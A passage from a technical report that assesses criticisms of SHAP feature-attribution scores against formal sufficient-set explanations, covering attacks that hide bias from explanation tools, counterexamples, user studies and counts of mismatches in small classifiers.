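| German Credit, LIME attack | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 53 |
| German Credit, SHAP attack | 0 | 2 | 93 | 25 | 87 | 18 |

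The result on COMPAS is clear and stable. The indices rank race, the sensitive feature, first in most instances, while the attacked tools usually miss it. According to Biradar and colleagues, the model's first stage classified the remaining instances as unrealistic, so the model used the harmless rule for them.

The German Credit result is much weaker than the headline figures suggest. Over ten runs against the SHAP attack, the indices ranked gender first in only 18 to 25 per cent of instances, with standard deviations of 23 and 28 percentage points. The conference version of the paper (Biradar et al., 2024) reports only the single-run figures and concludes that the indices are clearly more robust and reliable. The extended version gives the ten-run averages in an appendix. These averages still favour the indices over the attacked tools but don't support the claim that the indices reliably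 expose the bias.

The responsibility index looks best in the table partly because it produces many ties. On COMPAS, it also ranked each of the two harmless features first in about 60 per cent of instances, compared with about 15 per cent for the other two indices. The model's structure may explain this. When the biased and harmless rules give the same answer, fixing race and both made-up features guarantees the prediction regardless of the first stage. The three features then form a sufficient set, and they get the same responsibility score if no smaller AXp contains any of them.

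The comparison also favors the indices because LIME and the SHAP tool use only the model's outputs for the inputs they choose, whereas the procedure that lists AXps uses the model itself and covers every possible input. The attack therefore shows that one can deceive a method that samples inputs, but it provides little evidence about exact SHAP scores. Lundberg and Lee's original definition gives unlikely inputs little weight, so a harmless rule for unrealistic inputs would have little effect on exact scores computed with that definition.

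## Whether an irrelevant feature must score zero

Corrected SHAP scores and the indices over AXps improve on SHAP scores only if irrelevant features ought to score zero. Huang and Marques-Silva support this requirement mainly with a theorem about adversarial examples. The main difficulty with the requirement is that a feature is either relevant or not, so a single odd output among a thousand inputs can make a feature relevant.

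### The theorem about adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva measure the distance between an adversarial example and the instance by the number of features that differ (the Hamming distance). They don't limit this distance, but they require the set of changed features to be minimal in one of two senses. The set is irreducible if no proper subset of it can change the prediction, and smallest if no set with fewer features can.

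A feature occurs in some irreducible adversarial example exactly when it is relevant. The proof uses the fact that a feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp.

Suppose an adversarial example changes a set A of features, including an irrelevant feature j. Changing the features in A can change the prediction, so A contains a CXp. That CXp can't include j, so changing only other features in A is enough to change the prediction. An irreducible adversarial example therefore changes no irrelevant features. Neither does a smallest one, since every smallest set is also irreducible.

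Now suppose that j is relevant, and take a CXp that contains it. Some choice of values for the features in this CXp changes the prediction while all other features stay fixed. This choice must change every feature in the CXp, because otherwise a smaller set would be enough to change the prediction. The CXp therefore gives an irreducible adversarial example in which j changes.

The second half fails if only the smallest sets of changes count. The meningitis patient's AXps are {2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5, 6, 7}, so changing the diagnosis means changing at least one feature in each. Changing features 1 and 2 is enough. Features 3 to 7 occur only in sets of four, such as {2, 3, 4, 5}, so they are relevant but never part of a smallest adversarial example. Anyone who cares only about the fewest changes would need a stricter test of importance than relevance.

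Huang and Marques-Silva go beyond the theorem when they claim that the value of an irrelevant feature is "absolutely unimportant for either keeping or changing the prediction". This is right about keeping the prediction but wrong about changing it. In the four-feature function at (0, 0, 0, 1), feature 1 is irrelevant, and changing x2, x3 or x4 alone turns the output from 1 to 0. But this works only while x1 = 0, because if x1 were 1, the output would be 1 whatever the other features were. The theorem covers the features that an adversarial example changes, but x1 matters because it must keep its value for the change to work.

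The classifier with classes 0, 3 and 4 is a better case for the critics. The value of x2 never affects whether an input gets class 3, so at (1, 1) it matters neither for keeping the prediction nor for changing it. This suggests a weaker requirement that is harder to dispute, namely that a feature should score zero if its value does not affect, at any input, whether the model gives the prediction being explained.

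SHAP scores meet this weaker requirement when the only outputs are 0 and 1 and the distribution is uniform. In that case, a feature that never affects whether the output is 1 never affects the output at all, so fixing it never changes the average output. With three classes, SHAP scores fail the requirement, since feature 2 scores 1/2.

Research on databases gives the critics some independent support. Bienvenu and colleagues write that detecting relevance "may be considered a minimum requirement" for any measure of responsibility, and they rejected one of their own candidates because it failed this requirement. Their example is a query asking whether a network contains a route of three steps. The network has k places, each with a road that loops back to it and a road to a shared junction, and one more road leads out of the junction. Each loop satisfies the query alone, because a route can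 go round it three times, so only the loops are relevant. The rejected measure counts all the ways of matching the query to the network. It gives each loop 11/6 and the road out of the junction k/3, so with six or more loops the irrelevant road scores highest.

For the queries that Bienvenu and colleagues study, deleting an irrelevant fact from the database, or from any part of it, never changes the answer. A classifier's feature can't be deleted, however, because it always has some value, and a different value may matter, as with x1 in the four-feature function. The parallel between databases and classifiers therefore supports a score of zero when the question is which features one needs to fix, but offers less support when the question is how each value affects the output.

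### One exceptional input in 1,024

The next calculation is original to this report. A model has ten yes/no features, and its output equals x1 except at (1, 0, …, 0), where it is 0. The instance to explain has every feature equal to 1, so its output is 1.

Fixing x1 = 1 does not guarantee this output, because the exceptional input has x1 = 1 too. Also fixing any other feature j at 1 rules out that input, so {1, j} is sufficient. No set without feature 1 is sufficient. The AXps are therefore the nine pairs {1, 2} to {1, 10}, and all ten features are relevant. Without the exception, the model would copy x1, and the other nine features would be irrelevant.

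The SHAP scores barely register the exception. The average output is 511/1024 with nothing fixed, 511/512 with only feature 1 fixed, 1/2 with one or more of the others fixed, and 1 with feature 1 and at least one other fixed. Hence:

- Feature 1: 1/10 · 511/1024 + 9/10 · 1/2 ≈ 0.4999
- Each other feature: 1/10 · 1/1024 + 1/90 · 1/512 ≈ 0.00012

In the sufficiency game, feature 1 completes a sufficient set unless it arrives first, in which case the second feature to arrive completes the set. Feature 1 therefore scores 9/10, and the other features score 1/90 each.

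Another model also copies x1, except that it outputs 1 when all ten features are 0. At the instance where every feature is 1, fixing feature 1 now guarantees the output, and {1} is the only AXp.

| Model | AXps | SHAP score: feature 1 | Each other feature | Corrected score: feature 1 | Each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x1 | {1} | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, but 0 at (1, 0, …, 0) | {1, 2}, …, {1, 10} | 0.4999 | 0.00012 | 9/10 | 1/90 |
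| x1, but 1 at (0, 0, …, 0) | {1} | 0.4999 | −0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of these models differ on at most two of the 1,024 inputs, and a sensible person would explain the prediction in the same way for all three. By the critics' standard, SHAP scores are acceptable for the second model, where the nine minor features are relevant and have non-zero scores, but not for the third, where the same features are irrelevant and have scores of about the same size. This failure is an instance of I1, which Huang and Marques-Silva themselves regard as the mildest issue, and here it is too small to mislead anyone.

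The corrected scores meet the standard in all three models but are more sensitive to the exception, which lowers feature 1's score by a tenth. With twenty features, the exception would be only one input in about a million, but it would still lower feature 1's score by a twentieth. This is because the Shapley weights give as much total weight to the few small sets as to the many medium-sized ones. The Banzhaf index, which weighs all sets equally, gives feature 1 a score of 511/512 and each of the others 1/512 in the second model. A score can therefore meet the standard without giving a rare exception much influence.

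If relevance doesn't distinguish a feature that matters once in a thousand inputs from one that matters constantly, it is hard to treat it as the only correct measure of importance. Three years before the first counterexamples, *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) questioned whether such a measure exists. It argues that Shapley explanations and minimal sufficient sets aim at "fundamentally different ground-truth explanations", although the researchers who developed them had written as if there were only one. It adds that sometimes neither kind shows unambiguously how a model reaches its decision.

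This doesn't justify the worst SHAP scores. In the three-class classifier, the rule for output 3 has no rare exceptions, so a defender has no borderline case to cite.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Everything so far assumes that every combination of feature values is possible, which Létoffé and colleagues build into their definition of a model. In real data, some combinations are usually impossible. A loan applicant can't be 20 years old with 30 years of work experience, yet a sufficient set has to guarantee the prediction for that applicant too.

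If the input (1, 0, …, 0) could not occur, feature 1 would be sufficient in the ten-feature model and the other nine would be irrelevant again. A defender of SHAP can fairly object that their relevance depends on an input that will never occur. This objection is awkward for SHAP's critics. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) criticises informal attribution methods for sampling inputs unlike the real data, but it proposed scoring features by their share of AXps, which must hold for every such input.

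Excluding impossible inputs never makes a sufficient set insufficient, because there are fewer inputs to check, but it can create new sufficient sets. In the classifier with classes 0, 3 and 4, suppose that x1 = 0 never occurs with x2 = 1, so class 4 never arises. At (1, 1), x2 = 1 now implies x1 = 1, which guarantees the output 3. The AXps become {1} and {2}, so both features are relevant.

If the three remaining inputs are equally likely, the average output is 2, and fixing either feature raises it to 3. Each feature's SHAP score and corrected score are then both 1/2, so the critics' most extreme counterexample no longer holds. Domain constraints can therefore help defend SHAP, because a mismatch that occurs when features vary freely may not occur in the population where people use the model.

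Constraints between features also make relevance a less attractive measure of what the model does. Suppose a model copies x1 and never reads x2, but the two features always have the same value. At (1, 1), {2} is sufficient, and the corrected scores are 1/2 each. SHAP scores based on the conditional expectation, which Lundberg and Lee used in their definition, are 1/4 each. Both methods credit a feature the model ignores because, under such constraints, they measure what a feature's value reveals about the prediction. SHAP scores based on the marginal expectation, which the common software packages use, are 1/2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

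Létoffé and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids impossible inputs by checking sufficiency only on a sample, such as the model's training data. Relevance then depends on which inputs the sample includes. In the ten-feature model, a random sample of 100 inputs contains the exceptional one only about 9 per cent of the time. Small samples also let sets of features pass as sufficient when few or no inputs match them. For example, if seven of the nine minor features are fixed at 1, fewer than one of the 100 inputs will match on average. This set often passes because no matching input has the output 0, even though the set omits feature 1, the only feature that normally matters.

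### Sets that are almost sufficient

Probabilistic explanations also loosen the definition of relevance. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) presents probabilistic sufficient sets as a more flexible extension of strict ones. A feature is then relevant if it occurs in a minimal set that reaches some probability threshold.

In the ten-feature model, fixing x1 = 1 gives the output 1 in 511 of 512 cases, or about 99.8 per cent. With a threshold of 99 per cent, {1} meets the threshold and the other nine features become irrelevant, as common sense suggests. With a threshold of 99.9 per cent, they are all relevant again. Their relevance therefore depends on the threshold, and nothing in the model justifies choosing one threshold over the other.

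Using a threshold can also justify a nonzero SHAP score for a feature that is irrelevant under the strict definition. Suppose that a lender approves anyone with a good credit score, and anyone else who has both a job and a deposit. An applicant with a good credit score and a job, but no deposit, gets the loan. The only AXp is the credit score, so the job is irrelevant, but its SHAP score is 1/24 if the eight possible combinations are equally likely. If an explanation only has to give the same outcome 70 per cent of the time, the job becomes relevant. Five of the eight kinds of applicant get a loan, which is below the threshold, but three of the four kinds with a job do, so the job alone is enough.

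This doesn't work for the critics' main counterexamples. A feature can belong to a minimal passing set only if fixing it sometimes raises the share of inputs that get the prediction. In the four-feature function, fixing x1 = 0 never raises the share of inputs with the output 1, and in the switch at (1, 0, 1), fixing x3 = 1 never raises the share with the output 0. In the classifier with three classes, x2 never changes the share with the output 3. The feature stays irrelevant at every threshold in all three cases, so these examples still hold if the critics give up strict guarantees.

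Probabilistic sets thus help the critics more than the defence, because they remove the absurdity of the ten-feature example while the most important counterexamples still hold. But they require an arbitrary threshold and, as the repair of the game showed, the corrected scores no longer have to be zero for irrelevant features. Accepting near-sufficiency also concedes part of the defenders' case, because it gives weight to how often a set of values leads to the prediction, which is what the SHAP game measures in a yes/no classifier.

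### Whether people are misled

Huang and Marques-Silva say that SHAP scores mislead human decision-makers. They define "misleading" as a mismatch with relevance, so their proofs don't show what people believe after seeing the scores. Finding that out takes experiments, and the available studies only partly address the question.

People clearly read the scores as measures of importance. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), business researchers average a feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases and treat the result as its importance to the model. They also take larger values to mean that the feature pushes predictions up. Such readers would presumably take a score of zero to mean "unimportant", as the critics fear, but this evidence comes from interpretations in published research, not from testing readers.

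Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, ran two online experiments with 546 participants in total. They trained a model to predict Boston house prices from 12 features and chose two houses at random. They presented the SHAP scores as a bar chart, a waterfall plot (which adds up the scores step by step) or a force plot (which shows positive and negative scores pointing in opposite directions). In the main experiment, each participant saw two of the three formats, one for each house. A quiz tested whether participants understood how large each feature's effect was, whether it raised or lowered the price, and how the scores added up to the prediction.

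Bar charts and waterfall plots worked equally well, and force plots seemed to work worse, whatever the participants' skills and experience. The quiz tested whether people could read off what SHAP scores are designed to convey. It didn't test whether they knew which features would have been enough to determine the price, so a participant could get full marks and still draw the false conclusion that worries the critics.

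*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared how useful people thought an explanation was with how well they did on tests. Participants believed that Shapley explanations told them how to change an outcome, but they did about as well on the test as people given no explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different outcome, did improve performance. These are closely related to CXps, so the result favours the critics' approach for anyone who wants to change a decision.

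But in the same experiment, counterfactual explanations may have made people significantly worse at predicting what the model would do in other cases than having no explanation. A possible reason, according to the study, is that the explanations drew attention to the features people could change. An explanation based on a few sufficient or contrastive features might also mislead people.

Experts don't agree about SHAP either. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study on what European data-protection law requires of explanations, two participants called SHAP explanations "possible cognitively misleading", while another said they made the model understandable. Some found the plots confusing, and one found them too difficult. These are general impressions, which don't separate the accuracy of the scores from how they were presented.

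Professionals also misunderstand such scores for reasons unrelated to relevance. *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that many data scientists interviewed by Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts confused two kinds of "feature importance". One kind measures how the prediction responds to a small change in a feature's value. The other, which includes SHAP, compares the actual value with the alternatives. In Weerts's example of a 25-year-old, a high score of the second kind means that being 25 matters to the prediction, but you can't infer from it what would happen if the person were older.

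None of these studies tests the critics' claim, and a limited search found no other that does. To test it directly, researchers could show people a prediction, such as the one from the classifier with three classes, along with its SHAP scores, corrected scores or AXps. They would then ask whether changing feature 2 could change the output, and whether feature 1 alone guarantees it. They would also explain to half of the participants that a SHAP score is a share of the gap between the prediction and the average. If only the uninformed half answered wrongly, the problem would be calling the scores "importance" without explaining them. If both halves did, the critics would have evidence that the scores themselves mislead.

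## How widely the disagreement occurs

An experiment of that kind would show how people interpret a misleading score, but not how often they would encounter one. Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé prove that the mismatches exist for functions of any size and for smooth models, and they count them in small classifiers.

### Functions with any number of features

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* builds large functions out of smaller ones by adding one or two features that choose between them.

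An irrelevant feature with a non-zero score (I1) can be constructed from two different, non-constant functions f and g of the same features, where g outputs 1 wherever f does. An added feature selects f when it is 0 and g when it is 1. The input to explain sets the added feature to 1 and makes both f and g output 0. The added feature is irrelevant because, if fixing it along with some other features guarantees the output 0, then g is 0 on all the matching inputs and so is f, which makes the other features sufficient without it. But fixing it at 1 replaces the average of f and g with g alone. This never lowers the average output, and it raises the average when nothing else is fixed, so the score is positive. The construction works for any number of features from three up.

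A relevant feature with a score of zero (I3) can be built from two copies of one function, each with its own features, plus a selector feature that chooses which copy determines the output. The input to be explained gives both copies the same values, and both output 1. The selector is relevant because, if only the selected copy's features are fixed, the selector can switch to the other copy, which could output 0. The selector's score is zero because its contribution to any set of features is cancelled by its contribution to the set with the two copies' features swapped. The smallest case is the three-feature switch at (1, 1, 1). This construction needs an odd number of features, and a variant with one more feature produces I4 for every even number of features from four.

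The paper's proof that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score (I5) covers any number of features from four upwards. A formula shows how that score behaves in the family that extends the four-feature example. With n features, the output there is 0 only when x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other n − 1 features differs from the instance. Suppose that r of those others are still free. If x1 is fixed at 0, the share of inputs with output 0 is r/2^r, and if x1 is free, it is half that. Fixing x1 therefore lowers the average output by ½ · r/2^r. In a random order of arrival, r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1, which gives

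score of feature 1 = −(1/n) · (1 − (n + 1)/2^n)

The relevant features divide the rest of the gap equally.

| Number of features | Inputs with output 0 | Score of feature 1 | Score of each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 8 | −0.167 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 3 of 16 | −0.172 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 9 of 1,024 | −0.099 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 19 of 1,048,576 | −0.050 | 0.0026 |

With three features, the irrelevant feature does not have the largest SHAP score in absolute value. With ten, its score is about eight times as large as that of each relevant feature, although the model outputs 1 for all but 9 of its 1,024 inputs. The prediction then differs from the average output by less than 0.009, yet the irrelevant feature, feature 1, scores −0.099.

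So few inputs can produce a score this large because the Shapley formula gives the sets of each size the same total weight. When only one or two of the other features are still free, half of the remaining inputs with x1 = 0 have the output 0. The score of feature 1 mostly reflects the inputs close to the instance, where the outputs of 0 are.

For I1, the constructions guarantee about 2^(2^(n−1)) functions of n features. This is roughly the square root of the total number of functions, 2^(2^n), so with ten features the guaranteed share is about one in 2^512. The guaranteed numbers for the other issues are smaller still. Huang and Marques-Silva call these bounds "fairly loose", and an "arbitrary large number" of functions with these issues can still be a negligible share of all functions. The proofs show that the mismatches do not disappear beyond four features, but finding out how often they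 occur requires counting them.

### Models with continuous outputs

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (December 2024) argues that the problem is not confined to functions with a handful of outputs, and also affects models that predict a price or a probability. It defines relevance using the same tolerance δ as the corrected SHAP scores. For real-valued features, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output within δ of the prediction with probability 1, which ignores exceptions of probability zero.

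The earlier regression model with a free parameter α outputs 1 when x1 = 1, 1 + 2α when only x2 is 1, and 1 − 6α when both are 0. At (1, 1), feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores α, for any α. The next model has features between −1/2 and 3/2 and a continuous range of outputs. It outputs x1 if x1 is at least 1/2. Otherwise, it outputs x2 − 2 if x2 is below 1/2 and x2 + 1 if it is not. At (1, 1), the average output is 1/2 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed and 3/2 with x2 fixed. The decisive feature, x1, therefore scores 0 again, and the irrelevant feature, x2, scores 1/2.

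This model jumps at x1 = 1/2, which invites the objection that well-behaved models don't jump. A function is *Lipschitz-continuous* if some constant limits how fast its output can change relative to its input. Researchers train neural networks under such limits to make them resist adversarial examples. The Lipschitz example in the paper has two features between 0 and 2, and for positive α its formula can be rewritten as

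output = 1 + (x1 − 1) · s

The slope s depends on x2 and on the side of 1 on which x1 lies:

- If x1 is above 1, s is 1 + 4α for x2 up to 1, and then falls steadily to 1 at x2 = 2.
- If x1 is below 1, s is 1 for x2 up to 1, and then rises steadily to 1 + 28α at x2 = 2.

When x1 = 1, the output is 1 for every value of x2, so {1} is the only AXp at (1, 1). The slopes make the average output 1 − α overall and 1 + α when x2 = 1, so the SHAP scores are again 0 for x1 and α for x2.

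The wrong ranking remains throughout a small region around the original point, which matters because a real-valued measurement is almost never exactly 1. With α = 1, the output at (1.01, 1) is 1.05, and it can only vary between 1.01 and 1.05 if x1 stays fixed. With a tolerance of 0.05, {1} is still the only AXp, but feature 1's SHAP score is about 0.045, no longer exactly zero, while feature 2's is about 1.005.

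The Lipschitz limit restricts the mismatch in this family. With α = 1, the output can change 29 times as fast as x1. With α = 0.01, it can change at most 1.28 times as fast, and the irrelevant feature scores only 0.01.

For differentiable models, the paper sketches how to smooth the creases. In thin strips around them, polynomials replace the function, matching its values and its first n derivatives at the edges and keeping the same average. This yields a model that is differentiable n times, for any n one chooses. The paper's conclusion claims more, namely infinitely differentiable models, and a single polynomial is enough to justify that. With both features between 0 and 2, take

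output = 1 + 3 · (x1 − 1)² · (6 · (x2 − 1)² − 1)

At x1 = 1 the output is always 1. The average of (x1 − 1)² is 1/3 and the average of the last bracket is 1, so the average output is 2 with nothing fixed. The average is 0 with only x2 = 1 fixed, and 1 with x1 = 1 fixed, whether or not x2 is fixed too. The SHAP score of feature 1 is therefore ½ · (1 − 2) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0, and that of feature 2 is ½ · (0 − 2) + ½ · 0 = −1. For any tolerance below 3, {1} is the only AXp. A polynomial on a bounded range is also Lipschitz-continuous, so the example covers both properties.

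Smooth models can therefore produce the disagreement too. But all these models were built by hand, so they don't indicate how often this would happen in models fitted to data.

### All functions of four yes/no features

Huang and Marques-Silva made the broadest count by enumerating all functions of four yes/no features, covering 1,048,576 instances. Their headline percentages are the shares of functions with at least one bad instance, which are much higher than the shares of instances that are bad.

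| Issue | Functions with at least one case | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1: irrelevant feature, non-zero score | 99.67% | 781,696 | 18.6% of feature scores |
| I2: irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 | 10.0% of instances |
| I3: relevant feature, score of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 | at most 4.1% of instances |
| I4: I1 and I3 in the same instance | 3.96% | 5,728 | at most 0.55% of instances |

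The last column depends on what counts as one case, which the paper doesn't define. For I1, a case must be a feature, because the paper reports 96 cases for a classifier with only 64 instances. For I2, a case is an instance, because dividing the counts for the six benchmark classifiers by their numbers of instances gives the percentages the paper reports elsewhere. For I3 and I4, the unit is unclear, so the totals are only upper limits on the number of instances.

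A wrong ranking occurs in more than three out of five functions, but in one out of ten instances. Affected functions have a wrong ranking in an average of 2.6 of their 16 instances. The most extreme case, where every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one, occurred in a little over 1,500 instances, or about 0.15 per cent.

I1 is common because irrelevant features rarely score zero. Counting the possible patterns of CXps shows that the feature is irrelevant in 816,512 of the 4,194,304 instance-feature pairs. Nearly 96 per cent of those irrelevant features have a non-zero score, as might be expected because the null-player axiom applies in few cases.

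The issues also occur equally often for the two outputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively* proves that if an instance shows one of them, the same input also shows it under the negated classifier, because negation changes only the signs of the scores.

These rates probably do not carry over to larger functions, at least for functions chosen at random. A feature is irrelevant only if changing it alone leaves the output unchanged, which has a chance of 1/2. In addition, for each other feature j, if changing j alone leaves the output unchanged, changing both must do so too, which has a chance of 3/4. These conditions involve different inputs and are independent, so the chance that a given feature is irrelevant is at most ½ · (¾)^(n−1). This is 21 per cent for four features, 3.8 per cent for ten and 0.2 per cent for twenty. With twenty features, fewer than one instance in twenty has an irrelevant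 feature, and I1 and I2 can occur only in those instances. Yet a function of twenty features has about a million instances, so almost every function would still have some with I1. A share of functions close to 100 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often a user would meet these issues.

Random functions are a poor model of trained classifiers, though, and here the comparison favours the critics.

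### Trained classifiers and published trees

Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the exact SHAP scores with relevance at every possible input for the decision trees on which they had tested the SHAP tool. The datasets are standard artificial benchmarks, such as a six-bit multiplexer (mux6). In the table, "top features" means the two highest-ranked features for classifiers with six features, and the top three for the others.

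| Dataset | Features | Instances | Instances with a wrong ranking (I2) | Instances with an irrelevant feature among the top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% |

Across all six classifiers, 995 of 3,200 instances (31 per cent) have a wrong ranking, about three times the rate for the four-feature functions. In the two classifiers with ten features, 26 per cent of all feature scores are non-zero scores of irrelevant features, whereas for random functions of that size the figure could not exceed 3.8 per cent. This is probably because a decision tree makes each prediction with a few tests, leaving many features irrelevant to it. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six.

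The last column of the table is a better guide to the harm than the I2 rate, because a wrong ranking among features near the bottom would mislead few people. For mux6, more than half of the instances have a wrong ranking, but an irrelevant feature never reaches the top two. For xd6, at least two of the top three features are irrelevant in about a quarter of instances. In one of these, the irrelevant features 6 and 4 rank second and third out of nine, ahead of six relevant features.

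In their second report of September 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva examined two decision trees published by others, the tree for diagnosing meningitis and a textbook example that sorts watermelons into ripe and unripe. They found a wrong ranking for 151 of the meningitis tree's 768 possible inputs (19.7 per cent) and 82 of the watermelon tree's 486 (16.9 per cent). In the meningitis tree, two inputs also have a relevant feature with a score of zero.

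SHAP scores produce such a ranking for one patient in the meningitis tree. The tree predicts that the patient has the disease, and the AXps are {1, 5} and {1, 4}, where feature 1 is age, 4 is vomiting and 5 is the area where the patient lives. Feature 2 is petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, which this patient doesn't have. It is irrelevant but scores −0.143, while features 4 and 5 score 0.045 each. A doctor may find this ranking reasonable, because the absence of petechiae lowers the average prediction. But it isn't part of any minimal set of facts that guarantees the diagnosis, or of any minimal change that would reverse it.

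Huang and Marques-Silva say they chose these trees partly for their size and partly because the trees exhibit some of the issues, so the two rates don't estimate how often SHAP scores misrank features in a typical published tree. The same report includes a less obviously selected sample, based on five public datasets: a car evaluation, three artificial puzzles known as the monk's problems, and a set of postoperative patients. For each dataset they built a decision diagram, a graph that tests the features in a fixed order with one branch for each value. They drew 200 instances at random for each of the first four diagrams and found a wrong ranking in 23, 49, 64 and 64 of them. For the postoperative patients they used all 66 usable instances and found a wrong ranking in 22. The total is 222 of 866, or about 26 per cent.

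Wrong rankings occur in roughly a sixth to a third of the instances in most of these small models, with extremes of 3 and 59 per cent. All the figures use relevance as the standard, so for a reader who rejects it they measure only how much two methods differ. They also include every wrong ranking, however small the difference between the two scores.

### Numbers for classes

In some examples, the disagreement disappears when the model outputs 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class, instead of using the class labels as numbers. This is the same as scoring by the share of inputs that get the prediction, which already corrected the example with the classes 0, 3 and 4. It also corrects a three-feature example that Létoffé and colleagues use, with the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. The decisive feature, x1, originally scores 0 there, and the two irrelevant ones score 1/12 and −1/2. After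 the recoding, the scores are 1/2, 0 and 0, because the model's output is now equal to x1.

More generally, a decisive feature can't score 0 in a model with only two output values. Its contributions can't cancel in such a model, and adding the feature first always changes the average output because the model isn't constant.

If the features are also yes/no and the distribution is uniform, a decisive feature d always has a larger score, in absolute value, than any feature j that is not decisive. To see this, let E(S) be the share of inputs that agree with the instance on S but get the other output. Pair each order of arrival with the order in which d and j swap places. Let A be the features that arrive before both, and B the features other than d and j that arrive before the later of the two. The contributions, counted towards the prediction, are:

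| Who arrives first | Contribution of d | Contribution of j |
|---|---|---|
| j | E(B ∪ {j}) | E(A) − E(A ∪ {j}) |
| d | E(A) | 0 |

The total for d minus the total for j is E(B ∪ {j}) + E(A ∪ {j}), which is never negative. The sum of the two totals is E(B ∪ {j}) + 2E(A) − E(A ∪ {j}), which is also never negative because fixing a yes/no feature at most doubles a share. When A and B are empty, the difference and the sum are both positive, since j does not guarantee the prediction. The score of j is therefore smaller in absolute value than the score of d.

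With two classes and yes/no features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest score only where every AXp has at least two members. This rules out the starkest kind of counterexample but not the others. Replacing the class values 0 and 1 with any other two numbers multiplies every score by the same factor, so no ranking changes. The four-feature function, the switch and all the counts for four-feature functions therefore hold whichever two numbers are used.

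Recoding also doesn't settle the matter for models that output probabilities, as many classifiers do. Suppose the classes 0, 3 and 4 are divided by four and the results are read as the probability of repaying a loan. The model gives 3/4 whenever x1 = 1, 1 when only x2 is 1, and 0 when both are 0. At (1, 1) feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/8, and because the outputs are probabilities, their values are not arbitrary. Which features are decisive depends on what an explanation must preserve. If it must preserve the probability to within less than 1/4, {1} is the only AXp and the counterexample returns. If it must preserve only the decision to lend to anyone above 1/2, {1} and {2} are both AXps. Feature 1 then still scores 0 despite being decisive, but feature 2 is decisive too.

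### Unequal inputs

All the counts assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely. AXps don't depend on this assumption, although Huang and Marques-Silva justify it by saying that AXps implicitly rely on it too. A sufficient set has to guarantee the prediction for every possible input, however rare. As long as no input becomes impossible, changing the distribution alters the SHAP scores but doesn't change the AXps.

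Suppose the features remain independent but their values are no longer equally common. The irrelevant feature in the first construction above keeps a positive score, because g still outputs 1 wherever f does, so I1 is robust to this change. A score of exactly zero is easily lost. In the switch at (1, 1, 1), the score of x1 is proportional to the difference between the frequencies of x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, so it is zero only when the two are equal.

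In the two-feature case with the classes 0, 3 and 4, let p be the frequency of x1 = 1 and q the frequency of x2 = 1. The scores at (1, 1) are then

- Feature 1: (1 − p)(1 − 2q)
- Feature 2: 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

Feature 1 scores exactly 0 only if q = 1/2, but the irrelevant feature 2 has the larger score whenever q is below 3/4. Changing the distribution therefore removes the zero much more easily than it corrects the ranking.

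The Boolean example with the largest irrelevant score is more sensitive. Here are its scores at (0, 0, 0, 1) for different frequencies of x1 = 0, with the other features evenly split between 0 and 1.

| Frequency of x1 = 0 | Score of feature 1 (irrelevant) | Score of each relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.309 | 0.116 |
| 50% | −0.172 | 0.120 |
| 90% | −0.034 | 0.124 |

Rare values get larger scores because learning them changes the expectation more. If most people have x1 = 0, the irrelevant feature falls to last place, with a break-even frequency of about 65 per cent. A defender could therefore fairly attribute this example to the even split, though a critic could reply that the problem gets worse for people with rare values.

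The 768 inputs of the meningitis tree include every combination of symptoms. Estimating how many real patients would get a wrong ranking requires the frequency of each combination, both to compute the scores and to weight the cases. If some symptoms tend to occur together, some combinations may never occur, which can also change the AXps. None of the counts described here is adjusted in these ways, so they could overstate or understate the rate of wrong rankings in actual use.

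The evidence also doesn't include a large trained model. The biggest classifiers have ten features, and the biggest decision diagram has 248 nodes, while commercial models often use hundreds of features. In the trained trees, many features are irrelevant when each prediction depends on a few tests. This may well hold for larger models too, but that conclusion extrapolates from six artificial datasets. To check it, researchers would need to compute exact SHAP scores for a large model, or estimates with known error bounds, and determine whether each feature is relevant.

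## Whether the alternative scores can be computed

Running that check on a large model requires computing exact SHAP scores and deciding which features are relevant. Going through every set of features would do both, but 300 features have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, but they help more with SHAP scores than with the scores that SHAP's critics prefer.

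An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a fast algorithm can check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but few researchers believe this is possible (that P = NP). A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to count the pieces of evidence for any problem in NP. Such problems are probably harder still.

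### Exact SHAP scores on trees and circuits

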